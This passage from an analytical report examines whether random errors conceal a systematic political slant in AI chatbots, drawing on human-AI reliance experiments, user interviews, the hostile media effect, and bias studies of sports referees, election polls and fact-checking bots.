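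Erlei and colleagues also varied the random error, making it either small and frequent or large and rare. But its average size stayed almost the same, and the form of the systematic error changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show whether more random error hides a slant.

### The closest existing experiments

Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, varied both the amount of random error and the presence of a bias. In their online game, 435 participants drilled for oil on a map while an AI suggested where to drill. The researchers created three levels of accuracy by shifting the AI's suggestions by random distances. The biased versions ignored the environmental cost of drilling in forest, which the players had to pay.

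But Solans and colleagues told participants about the bias, so they could not test whether anyone would discover it. They measured scores and reliance, and reported the effects of noise and bias separately. The bias had a small effect, lowering average or median scores by one to three points out of 100.

Random error greatly reduced reliance on the AI. Players with the least accurate AI soon drilled about as far from its suggestions as they would have by choosing squares at random. Random error may therefore limit the harm from a slant, even if it also hides the slant, because people stop following the advice. However, players saw the oil yield immediately after every click, which made bad advice much easier to recognise than it is with a chatbot.

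Players largely ignored the least accurate version of the AI, but when surveyed, their median acceptance of the AI differed by less than five points out of 40 between accuracy levels. Their behaviour therefore revealed more about their response to its errors than their survey answers did.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn when an AI errs. Workers on a simulated assembly line had to decide whether objects were defective. They could accept an AI's verdict or have a computer work out the answer, which neither earned nor cost them anything. Accepting a correct verdict earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The AI's errors followed a rule, such as "always wrong about small circles".

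Bansal and colleagues found that people learned an AI's pattern of errors more easily when the pattern was simple and had no random exceptions. One worker first learned to reject the AI's verdicts on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and recognised only after about 45 rounds that all small circles were a problem. The finding is the most direct evidence here that randomness makes a pattern of errors harder to learn. However, the exceptions in this experiment made the pattern itself less consistent, whereas a chatbot's random errors add mistakes outside the pattern. The researchers also measured workers' winnings rather than asking them to describe the rule.

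| Study | Participants | Pattern of AI error | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* | 769 | skewed training data, or worse performance for one race | perceived bias |
| Vicente and colleagues | 86 | always wrong on one kind of image | reliance |
| Vicente and Matute | 616 | always wrong on one kind of image | detection of errors, reliance |
| Glickman and Sharot | 120 | bias or noise | perceived and actual influence |
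| University of Washington | 528 | neutral, moderate or severe bias | reliance |
| He and colleagues | 705 | political lean, with errors left uncontrolled | perceived lean, change in trust |
| Erlei and colleagues | 611 | systematic errors in one of two tasks | reliance, trust |
| Solans and colleagues | 435 | three levels of noise, with or without a disclosed bias | scores, reliance |
| Bansal and colleagues | 25 per condition | errors that followed a rule, with or without exceptions | winnings |

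No published experiment appears to vary both random error and slant and then measure whether people detect the slant. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

### How to test the claim

A direct test could use simulated fact-checking chatbots. Each participant would see 200 verdicts from one chatbot on claims by two parties, A and B, and learn the correct answer after each. The parties would be fictional, to keep existing political expectations out of the results. Both would make the same number of true and false claims, and the researchers would choose at random which party the slant favoured. In the table, the slant favours A.

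| Chatbot | Slanted errors | Random errors | Expected split, A to B | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors, fair | 0 | 16 | 8 to 8 | 0 |
| Few errors, slanted | 12 | 4 | 14 to 2 | 3.0 |
| Many errors, fair | 0 | 64 | 32 to 32 | 0 |
| Many errors, same slant | 12 | 52 | 38 to 26 | 1.5 |
| Many errors, stronger slant | 24 | 40 | 44 to 20 | 3.0 |

Slanted and fair chatbots would make the same number of errors, so the error rate alone would not reveal the slant. A virtual coin toss would decide which party each random error helped. Some fair chatbots would therefore look slanted by chance, as real ones do.

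If a chatbot makes many errors instead of few, but still only 12 slanted ones, the statistical evidence of slant is half as strong, so participants' sensitivity should fall even if they interpret the evidence perfectly. Raising the number of slanted errors to 24 makes the evidence as strong as it was with few errors. If participants still detected the slant less well than in the chatbot with few errors, the cause would be psychological.

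Accusations against the fair chatbots would show whether random errors also change people's threshold for calling a chatbot slanted, since a change in that threshold makes accusations against fair and slanted chatbots rise or fall together.

Suppose people's d′ is 1.5 for a chatbot with few errors, which is half of what a careful count could achieve, and falls to 0.75 when random errors halve the evidence. The experiment would need about 100 participants per chatbot, or 500 in all, to have 80% power to detect that fall. It would need about 360 per chatbot to detect a smaller psychological effect, such as a fall from 1.5 to 1.1 when the evidence is equally strong.

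Participants should first say how far they would rely on the chatbot's next verdict about each party, because asking about slant first would alert them to it. They should then say whether its errors tended to favour one party. Those who answer no should still choose the party it more likely favoured, since people sometimes register more than they report. Finally, they should estimate how many errors helped each party. Before the experiment, half the participants could read that users had complained about bias, and the other half that users had complained about errors. This would settle the question of wording that Jakob and colleagues left open.

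A second version could test whether random errors lead people to check. Participants would have to give up a small part of their payment to see the correct answer. If the rival prediction is right, those with an error-prone chatbot would pay for more checks and so find more of its slanted errors.

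## How chatbot users and news audiences interpret errors

Until someone runs such an experiment, the main evidence on how people interpret a chatbot's mistakes is what people say about those mistakes. If random errors hide a slant because users excuse each one, users should remember mistakes, blame them on an innocent cause and still think the chatbot is impartial. Interviewers have found people who do all three, but it is much harder to tell whether the mistakes affect their belief that the chatbot is impartial.

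### What users remember

In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India who used a chatbot at least once a week and followed the news at least somewhat closely. Each interview lasted an hour, according to CNTI's *About This Study*. Interviewees shared their screens, explained what they were doing as they used a chatbot, and reviewed old conversations, so the researchers could watch some of the habits people described.

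In *Action, Ease & Personalization*, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) report that well over half of their interviewees recalled getting wrong information from a chatbot, but few could describe a particular case. No interviewee considered the errors a reason to stop using chatbots. One in India had lost money by following a chatbot's advice and still asked for predictions about shares, though very sceptically. However, a few people in each country avoided using chatbots for the latest news because they had received outdated answers.

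Most of the errors that people could describe favoured no side. A chatbot gave one interviewee last year's college football schedule. Another noticed that all the articles a chatbot linked to were from early 2024, and a third, who worked in law, caught chatbots inventing facts about court cases. People usually responded by rephrasing the question or telling the chatbot to correct itself, as if the error were a fault they could fix. Users who think errors are accidental would be likely to respond this way.

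Forgetting could hide a slant more simply. Someone who remembers only that a chatbot has sometimes been wrong can't tell which party the mistakes helped, and so has no pattern to explain away. Participants in the placement experiment by Jakob and colleagues found most of the panel's mistakes but missed what they had in common. Most of CNTI's interviewees couldn't look for a pattern because they no longer remembered the mistakes they had come across.

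The finding that errors had put nobody off is limited because CNTI excluded anyone who used chatbots less than once a week, including people who had given up on them after a few bad answers. Such people might differ considerably from regular users. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on a large international survey, found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Some of those non-users may have stopped because of errors and others may never have started, but interviews with regular users leave out both groups.

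### Why users think chatbots are neutral

Some of CNTI's interviewees worried about bias in chatbots, while others thought chatbots were less biased than their other sources of information. Several Americans in the second group reasoned that a chatbot draws on many outlets with different points of view, and one said that chatbots "don't have an opinion". An interviewee in India compared them to a library. Another used the chatbot Perplexity to escape the one-sided views of officials and news channels.

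Users who worried about slant had no better evidence than those who did not. One feared that chatbots might secretly promote products. Another wanted to know what percentage of an answer came from each source, and would have liked Fox News and CNN to count equally. Those percentages would not show whether the chatbot's mistakes favored one side.

Researchers at Northwestern University heard similar views in a separate set of 20 interviews. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, quotes one of the researchers, Nick Hagar, on the results. All 20 people preferred asking an AI system to going directly to a news publisher, and participants described AI as more convenient and less biased. They knew that the answers were imperfect but accepted this for the convenience. Some looked for a familiar source, such as CNN, among the citations and trusted the answer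 because they trusted that source, often without opening the link.

Some people know that chatbots make mistakes and also think they are less biased than the news. They say chatbots are neutral because their sources are varied and reputable and because a machine has no opinions. They do not argue that a chatbot must be fair because its mistakes hurt everyone.

The interviewee who worked in law comes closest to fitting the interpretive account. Catching the invented cases led this person to start checking legal answers against books and Google searches, but they still generally trusted chatbots to give a balanced view of the news. But nothing suggests that they would have been more suspicious of slant if the chatbots had made fewer mistakes.

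People can also believe a machine is neutral without having seen it make errors. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes two experiments in which 408 and 789 Americans read an article about gun regulation with three arguments on each side. Everyone read the same text, but the byline named a human journalist, an AI system or both. Readers who thought AI alone had written the article rated its author as less biased than readers who thought a journalist had, by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The difference appeared only among people whose attitude to AI was negative or moderate.

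An interviewee might therefore believe a chatbot is neutral because of an assumption about machines, and forgive its errors because it is convenient, with the two being unrelated. Comparing people who recall many errors with people who recall few would not show whether errors cause the belief. Heavy users see more errors, but they probably also use chatbots heavily because they like and trust them. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign who sees errors.

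The samples are also small. CNTI generally reported a theme if at least three interviewees in one country shared it, and it cautions that its method shows the range of people's experiences, not how common they are. Both sets of interviews include users who forgive errors, but they can't show what share of users do so, or whether forgiving users outnumber those who become suspicious.

### Which answers users check

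CNTI's interviewees checked answers when one contradicted what they already believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences, but none checked systematically. One person in India, for example, checked whether ChatGPT's answers about the price of gold matched their own thinking. People looking into their legal rights confirmed the answers with government websites or law firms.

The second habit is sensible and doesn't favour either party. But a wrong verdict on a politician's claim rarely harms the user, so the first habit matters more for political answers. As a result, people examine a lopsided sample of errors, mostly those that go against their own side.

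The effect can be large. The fact-checking chatbot's 1,000 answers include 100 errors, 60 that help party A and 40 that help party B. Suppose users check half of the answers that displease them and a tenth of those that please them, and that checking a wrong answer always exposes the error. The table shows what a supporter of each party would find. It also includes a fair chatbot with 100 errors and a slanted one with no random errors, just the 20 systematic errors that help A.

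| Chatbot | User supports | Errors found that help A | Errors found that help B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted, with random errors | A | 6 | 20 |
| Slanted, with random errors | B | 30 | 4 |
| Fair, with random errors | A | 5 | 25 |
| Fair, with random errors | B | 25 | 5 |
| Slanted, no random errors | A | 2 | 0 |
| Slanted, no random errors | B | 10 | 0 |

The chatbot's slant favors A, but the supporter of A finds more than three times as many errors that hurt A as errors that help it, and would conclude that the chatbot leans towards B. The supporter of B correctly concludes that it leans towards A, but a fair chatbot would have left almost the same impression. Neither user can learn much about the slant from their own checks.

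Without random errors, the checks would be much more informative. A's supporter would still examine few of the slanted errors, but the two they found would both help A, and nobody would find an error that helped B. Selective checking misleads A's supporter about the direction of the slant only because some random errors help B.

The way people check answers can also hide a slant. The most common method among CNTI's interviewees was to ask a second chatbot the same question, which exposes an error only if the second chatbot doesn't make it too. Others told the chatbot to use only "verified" sources and then assumed that the answer matched them. Links can reassure even people who never open them. One American felt no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

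People may overstate in surveys how often they follow a chatbot's links. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues saw few people follow links diligently, but in a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and territories, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. That is nearly half of the 9% who used chatbots for news at all. The samples differ, and the institute warns that self-reports of clicking may be too high or too low.

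The same survey offers some support for the rival prediction, that unreliable answers make people careful. Chatbot users who clicked through were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn more about its source. Checking could expose individual errors, but users who check only the answers they dislike would still find a lopsided sample of the errors.

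### Less forgiveness for the news

The CNTI interviewees who forgave chatbots were much harder on news organisations. They complained of bias, commercial motives and sensationalism in the news, and had little patience with its errors. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from conversation, because a user can tell a chatbot to try again but can't do that with a printed article.

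Another possible reason is that people suspect journalists of misleading them on purpose. In a survey that Gallup and the Knight Foundation published in 2020, most Americans thought that inaccuracies in the news were deliberate. Respondents were probably thinking of outlets they distrust, so they might judge a mistake in their own newspaper less harshly. Asking the same question about chatbots would directly test whether people consider a chatbot's errors more innocent than a reporter's.

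Psychologists have studied suspicion of journalists since the 1980s. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. The reports dealt largely with Israel's responsibility for the killings. Sixty-eight students were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 were neutral or had mixed feelings. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in Israel's favour), with 5 as fair.

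| Students' answers | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the coverage (1 to 9) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel judged favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel judged unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each group thought the coverage favoured the other side, a pattern now called the hostile media effect. They also inferred intent. The pro-Arab students thought the programmes' editors personally favoured Israel, while the pro-Israeli students thought the editors were somewhat against it.

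The two middle rows are in effect direction counts made from memory, and the partisans' counts pointed in opposite directions. The groups differed partly in what they had seen or remembered. They also differed in what they considered fair, since they still disagreed about the bias after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for the content each student had perceived. A chatbot user who keeps a mental tally of slanted answers could go wrong in both ways, by misremembering the answers and by misjudging which ones are fair.

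In both camps, students who considered themselves better informed about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. These students also cared most about the conflict, so the study can't fully separate the effect of knowledge from that of involvement.

The effect needs strong feelings. Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% said it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of the two main candidates to rate particular articles, and the supporters did not generally see them as biased against their side. Few of these participants felt strongly about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the campaign.

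Later researchers have found the effect in coverage of subjects including abortion, genetically modified food, elections and global warming. Krismer's University of Vienna thesis, *The Hostile Media Effect*, calls it "quite robust" after 35 years of research. The 2025 article on AI-written news cites an earlier meta-analysis that found the effect to be small to moderate.

Whether readers see bias in a text can depend on who they think wrote it. In an experiment by Gunther and Liebhart, cited in the same article, partisans read a text about genetically modified food. They saw hostile bias when it was attributed to a journalist, but not when the same text was attributed to a student. If readers respond to a chatbot as they do to a journalist, random errors will lead them to accuse it of slant even when it has none, but if they respond as they did to the student, they are more likely to assume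 its errors are innocent.

Politicians could change how users interpret a chatbot's errors. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling people that the chatbot was biased against their party made it less persuasive. The warning worked without any change in the chatbot's errors, so a public campaign against a chatbot could make its users suspicious whether or not it had a slant.

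### Complaints from both sides

Accusations from both left and right don't show that coverage is balanced, though editors sometimes conclude that they do, and a chatbot's developer might do the same. If the coverage in the Beirut study had been more favourable to Israel, and every student's rating had risen by one point, the averages would have been 3.9 among pro-Israeli students and 7.7 among pro-Arab students. Both groups would still have thought the coverage hostile. When partisans misjudge coverage this badly, complaints from both sides rule out only a very large slant.

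The study also did not establish that the original coverage was balanced. The two partisan averages were almost equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides, but the neutral students' average of 3.8 was closer to the pro-Israeli view. Vallone and colleagues warned against treating the neutral students as arbiters. Those who knew little about the conflict saw a bias against Israel, while better-informed neutral students gave ratings about midway between those of the two partisan groups. The researchers had no independent measure of fairness and left the question open.

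Random errors also give each side genuine mistakes to complain about. With the error-prone fact-checking chatbot, A's supporters find 20 errors that hurt their party and B's supporters find 30 that hurt theirs. Both groups can prove all their complaints. If the chatbot made only its slanted errors, B's supporters would have ten valid complaints and A's supporters would have none.

Counting complaints helps reveal a slant only if the two sides check and complain equally. If each party has one supporter checking, the two find 36 errors that help A and 24 that help B, the same 60:40 ratio as in the full record. With two supporters of A for every supporter of B, the totals become 42 and 44, and the slant disappears from the count. An even larger or angrier group of A's supporters would make the chatbot appear to favour B.

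Complaints are also a poor sample of what people think. Vallone and colleagues point out that partisans who are content with the coverage, or pleased by a bias in their favour, seldom write in. Some who do complain may not believe their own accusations and may only want better treatment in future. Other complaints are justified, and a developer who treats complaints from both sides as proof of fairness would dismiss those too.

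Reports that a chatbot favours side A are more informative when A's supporters agree with them. The hostile media effect makes those supporters inclined to see a slant towards side B, so it can't explain their agreement.

### A slant that users did see

Something similar happened when Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each. People compared the anonymous answers head to head, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

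Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger left-leaning slant, as the hostile media effect would predict, and saw one in the models of all eight companies. But Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven companies, although the effect should have inclined them to see a right-leaning one. The hostile media effect therefore can't explain the whole result.

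This is evidence against any general claim that users don't notice slant. But the setting differed from ordinary chatbot use in several ways that probably made the slant easier to see.

Most importantly, the slant that Hall and his co-authors studied was in opinions rather than factual mistakes. They asked about contentious subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty, on which people may accept the same facts but weigh values differently. A model made by the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. A reader can tell which side the model takes from that one answer, but not from a single wrong verdict on a politician's claim. There were also few factual errors to hide the slant, because most of the questions had no correct answer.

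The researchers also told people what to look for and gave them a second answer to compare. Crosby's students perceived more discrimination when they saw all the salary figures together, and people who see two answers side by side may likewise notice what one leaves out. Left and right are also familiar categories, unlike the pattern of department placements that Jakob and colleagues' participants missed.

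Because the answers were anonymous, people could not rely on a company's reputation. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round, with models released by late summer 2025, in which people rated Grok furthest left. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is a prominent critic of "woke" AI, and users who knew they were judging Grok might well have expected the opposite. In that round, Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models.

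Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports average scores of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats. If people scored each answer −1, 0 or +1, the average of one person's 18 judgments could have a standard error of up to 0.24, which is larger than o3's average slant. Averaging the roughly 7,500 evaluations of each of the 24 models reduces the standard error to about 0.01. The average can therefore establish a slant that many individual raters could not have been sure of.

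The average rating still measures perception, and Hall acknowledges that an answer can seem neutral but be wrong, or seem slanted but be right. The study reduces this problem by using questions about values, but as a result its ratings can't show whether anyone would notice a slant in factual errors.

The format of an answer also affects how slanted it looks. *The Washington Post* tested ChatGPT by counting how often its answers gave only left-leaning arguments. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun that got similar results with the newspaper's instructions, which limited answers to 30 words and so left little room for a second point of view. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the limit and to 34% without any of the special instructions.

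When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral, people perceived less slant and rated the answers more highly. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", according to Harrison. In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the quality of answers more highly when raters considered them unslanted. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make chatbots sound even-handed. Doing so may remove much of the slant on questions of value, but on questions of fact a chatbot could acknowledge both sides in every answer and still make most of its mistakes in favour of one party. Its users would then have even less reason to check.

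## Slants found in large records: referees, polls and fact-checking bots

A slant too small for any one user to notice can still show up in a long enough record of decisions. Researchers have looked for slants in the records of referees, polling firms and fact-checking bots, all of which make many ordinary errors. Because nobody planted these errors, investigators first have to work out what a fair record would look like. Most disputes over their findings are about what that fair record should be.

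### Fouls in professional basketball

In National Basketball Association (NBA) games, three referees decide in an instant whether a player has committed a foul, a breach of the rules that usually involves illegal contact. Price and Wolfers (2007), in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, tested whether the referees' race affects those decisions. Their data covered every regular-season game from 1991–92 to 2003–04, with more than 260,000 records, each for one player in one game. The league assigns referees without regard to the teams, so the same players face crews of different racial make-up more or less by chance.

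When the number of white referees rose from zero to three, Black players were called for 0.12 to 0.21 more fouls per 48 minutes relative to white players, an increase of 2.5% to 4.5%. The range covers estimates made with nine sets of statistical controls, the strictest of which compared only teammates in the same game.

No spectator could have noticed this difference. At 0.18 fouls per 48 minutes, a player who is on court for 30 minutes a game gets about one extra foul every nine games when the whole crew is of the other race. Players receive about 2.5 fouls a game, and the number varies for many other reasons. If it varies as much as independent chance events would, a fan following one player would need about 3,100 games under each kind of crew to detect the difference with 80% power, and a season has only 82 games.

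Raw foul counts misleadingly suggest the opposite slant. White players received 4.97 fouls per 48 minutes and Black players 4.33, but white players were taller and heavier and more often played centre, where players are called for more fouls. The gap disappears when Price and Wolfers allow for such differences.

An observer already attended every NBA game and reviewed video clips with the officials afterwards, and the league's commissioner called the referees the "most ranked, rated, reviewed, statistically analyzed and mentored group of employees" anywhere. But a reviewer who checks whether each call was justified can approve every one and still miss a slant in how referees decide the doubtful ones. Some of the slant may also have been in fouls that referees didn't call, which attract less attention than the ones they did. In the raw figures, Black players were called for about the same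 number of fouls whatever the crew's racial makeup, while white players were called for fewer by mostly white crews.

The effect on results was large enough to matter. In an average game, one team gives Black players about 15 percentage points more of its playing time than its opponent does. By one of Price and Wolfers' larger estimates, that team's chance of winning was 3.4 percentage points lower with an all-white refereeing crew than with an all-Black one.

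One alternative explanation is that players behave differently in front of referees of another race. If they had played more aggressively, their blocks and steals should have increased, but both fell. Free-throw accuracy, which referees can't affect, did not change.

The published statistics list the three referees in each game but not which one called each foul. The NBA had records of questionable calls by individual referees but refused to share them. Price and Wolfers could therefore show that the make-up of the crew mattered, but could not identify slanted referees or tell whether white referees, Black referees or both were responsible.

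### Baseball umpires with and without cameras

When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike, which helps the pitcher, or a ball, which helps the batter. *Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2007) covers 2.1 million pitches from the 2004 to 2006 Major League Baseball seasons. Umpires had to rule on 1.13 million of them and called about 32% strikes. When the umpire and pitcher had the same race or ethnicity, the share of strikes was 0.27 percentage points higher after statistical controls, but the difference was not statistically significant.

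The researchers then compared games by how closely the umpire was monitored. Eleven of the 30 ballparks had QuesTec, a camera system that recorded where each pitch went. In parks without it, the strike rate was 0.63 percentage points higher under a matching umpire, a statistically significant difference. In parks with it, the rate was 0.35 points lower, which was not significant. They found similar contrasts between poorly and well attended games, and between ordinary pitches and those that could end the batter's turn.

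The overall average had hidden the effect because it combined games with a slant and games without one. An audit that pools all conditions can therefore miss a slant that appears only under some of them, even if random error is low.

Even in the parks without cameras, the slant was tiny. A team's pitchers throw about 150 pitches a game and the umpire rules on about 80 of them, so a matching umpire would give them one extra strike every two games. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference of 0.63 percentage points, a fan would have to record about 86,000 rulings by matching umpires and as many by others, which would take more than 1,000 games of each kind for one team's pitchers.

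The league's own standard could not have exposed the slant either. It rated an umpire's performance as substandard if more than 10% of calls differed from QuesTec's, whichever side those calls helped. With about 160 rulings in a game, an umpire could make 16 wrong calls and still pass. If the finding is correct, the cameras reduced the slant without anyone having to discover it first, because umpires knew that someone was checking their calls.

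### How much the baseball data can show

The published version of *Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) reports the same pattern in more than 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008. Critics have questioned how much of the pattern comes from the statistical model.

Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, reconstructed the data for poorly attended games and found a similar effect of 0.76 percentage points, which just reached statistical significance. If umpires of every race favour their own group equally, as the original model assumes, they gave about 2,900 undeserved strikes to pitchers of their own race, nearly all by white umpires to white pitchers. But the data fit equally well if white umpires were fair and the few minority umpires miscalled just over 100 pitches, mostly in favour of minority pitchers. The data therefore suggest a slant but don't show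 which group it hurts overall.

Birnbaum also found that removing a single umpire could make the result non-significant. This is less damaging than it sounds, because he removed the umpires who most favoured their own group, and dropping the most extreme cases weakens almost any borderline result. Still, the data can't rule out that only a few umpires were biased. Birnbaum accepted that the study was evidence of some bias.

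Later studies also conflict with the original. Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* reviews two of them. Hamrick and Rasp analysed more than 13 million pitches from 1989 to 2010 and found no significant racial effect in their full model. Tainsky, Mills and Winfree used data from 1997 to 2008 and found no significant effect when they gave each umpire and pitcher a single baseline strike rate. Parsons and his co-authors had used two baselines for each person, one for parks with QuesTec and one for parks without. Both choices are defensible, since some people may have adapted to the cameras more than others.

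How researchers classify umpires by race can also affect the result. One umpire made about a tenth of all the rulings by minority umpires, and the two research teams classified him differently. The working paper *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* discusses the effects of classification, data, time period and model.

Even with millions of pitches on record, random error remains a problem because the comparison depends on a much smaller number. In a comment on the review, one of the critics noted that Black umpires ruled on only about 2,550 pitches by Black pitchers from 2004 to 2008. The share of strikes in a group that size has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the supposed slant. An auditor measuring how a chatbot treats a small party faces the same problem, however many answers about large parties are available.

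The researchers also disagree about whether the players noticed the slant. Parsons and his co-authors concluded that pitchers who expected an unfavourable umpire threw more pitches that left little room for judgment. If so, the pitchers had detected a slant that no spectator could see. But Tainsky, Mills and Winfree found no such change in their models, and the review expresses doubt that pitchers could recognise a slant affecting about one pitch per team per game.

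### The error that polls share

Polls are easier to check than referees because they can later be compared with the election result. A poll's stated margin of error covers only sampling variation, the chance differences that come from questioning some voters and not others. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error (root mean square) was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins implied.

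They divided the error into a part shared by all the polls of an election and a part that varied from poll to poll. The shared part averaged about two points in one direction or the other. If the shared errors follow a bell curve, an average size of two points corresponds to a root mean square of about 2.5. The split is then roughly

3.5² ≈ 2.5² + 2.4²,

so about half of the mean squared error was common to all the polls of an election.

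Random variation makes this shared error easy to excuse. Suppose the polls of an election overstate one candidate by an average of two points and vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Nearly three quarters will still land within 3.5 points of the result, so most polling firms could attribute their misses to sampling error.

Counting how many polls erred in each direction would often fail to reveal the error even after the election. The collection has about seven polls per election, and in this example each has an 80% chance of erring towards the overstated candidate. The count is significant only if all seven err the same way, which would happen about 21% of the time. Averaging the errors would give a significant result about 60% of the time. The count is weaker because it treats a miss of half a point and a miss of six points alike.

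Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls share errors because firms have similar trouble reaching some groups of voters and use similar rules to predict who will vote. The resulting slant can favour different parties in different elections, so it need not reflect a lasting preference for one party.

### Two fact-checking bots

Fact-checking bots can also share an error, but there is no equivalent of an election result to check their answers against. The largest record of these bots comes from Renault, Mosleh and Rand's study of requests to Grok and Perplexity on X. The number of requests differs between versions of the study. An early version gave almost 1.4 million, according to the publication Indicator, and the February 2026 version, *@Grok Is This True?*, gave 1,671,841. The fifth version, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack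 and Warren cite its figure of 1,555,275.

The bots look more accurate in the new version. In the February version, both bots agreed with human fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. On the 188 posts in the September version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost matching the fact-checkers' 59.3% agreement with one another.

This sample of 188 posts is much too small to test Grok-3 for a political slant. If half of the posts came from each party, Grok-3's rate of agreement with the fact-checkers would have to differ by about 20 percentage points between the parties for an auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

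The full record is large enough that random error is no obstacle. With 1.5 million requests divided evenly between two parties, an auditor could detect a difference of about a fifth of a percentage point in how often a bot rejects each party's posts. But the record doesn't show which rejections were mistakes.

Comparing the bots with each other helps only a little. They gave the same rating to only about half of the posts they both rated. They flatly contradicted each other on 13.6%, and in most of those cases at least one bot must have been wrong. Counting which party each contradiction favoured could show that the bots differ in slant, but not which one was fair. Agreement also depends on the rating scale. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge whether a post's central claim was accurate, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

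### Why the partisan gap is not itself a slant

Both bots rejected Republican posts more often than Democratic ones, but a difference in verdicts can arise without any difference in errors. Let b be the base rate, here the share of a party's checked posts that are false. If the bot rejects a share h of false posts and a share f of true ones, then

share of posts rejected = bh + (1 − b)f.

For a fair bot, h and f are the same for both parties, so the gap between the parties is the difference in their base rates multiplied by (h − f). In the following example, 50% of party A's checked posts and 30% of party B's are false.

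| Bot | False posts rejected | True posts rejected | All of A's posts rejected | All of B's posts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, few errors | 90% | 10% | 50% | 34% |
| Fair, many errors | 70% | 30% | 50% | 42% |
| Slanted against B | 90% | 10% for A, 20% for B | 50% | 41% |

The first bot rejects far more of A's posts even though it treats the parties alike. The third also rejects more of A's posts, but its slant hurts B, so anyone who judged it by the gap in rejections would get the direction of its slant wrong.

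The last two bots produce almost the same record, one because it makes many random errors and the other because it is slanted against B. Random errors narrow the gap between the parties because they make a bot worse at telling true posts from false ones. An observer who sees a gap of eight or nine points can't tell which kind of bot produced it, even with millions of verdicts, without knowing which verdicts were wrong.

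Base rates can also differ because of which posts people choose to check. Suppose each party publishes 10,000 posts, 20% of them false, and users request checks on 2% of each party's true posts, 8% of A's false posts and 4% of B's false posts. They would check 160 true and 160 false posts by A, but 160 true and 80 false posts by B. Half of A's checked posts would be false, compared with a third of B's, even though the parties were equally truthful.

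The choice of which posts to check on X is not neutral. Renault and colleagues found that both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to ask fact-checking bots about posts by Republicans. In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write corrections and rate one another's, and other users can request a note. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), volunteers more often annotate Republican posts, while requests more often target Democratic ones.

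Wack and Warren show how much the choice of claims affects the mix of verdicts. Of the posts that users asked about in early 2026 and that Grok judged true or false, it called 51.4% true. Volunteers who annotated posts from the same collection classed them as "not misleading" in 27.3% of their notes. Across 39 professional fact-checking organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true", but at one of them, Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, 73.7% were. These differences are little help in judging who is more accurate, because the organisations checked different claims.

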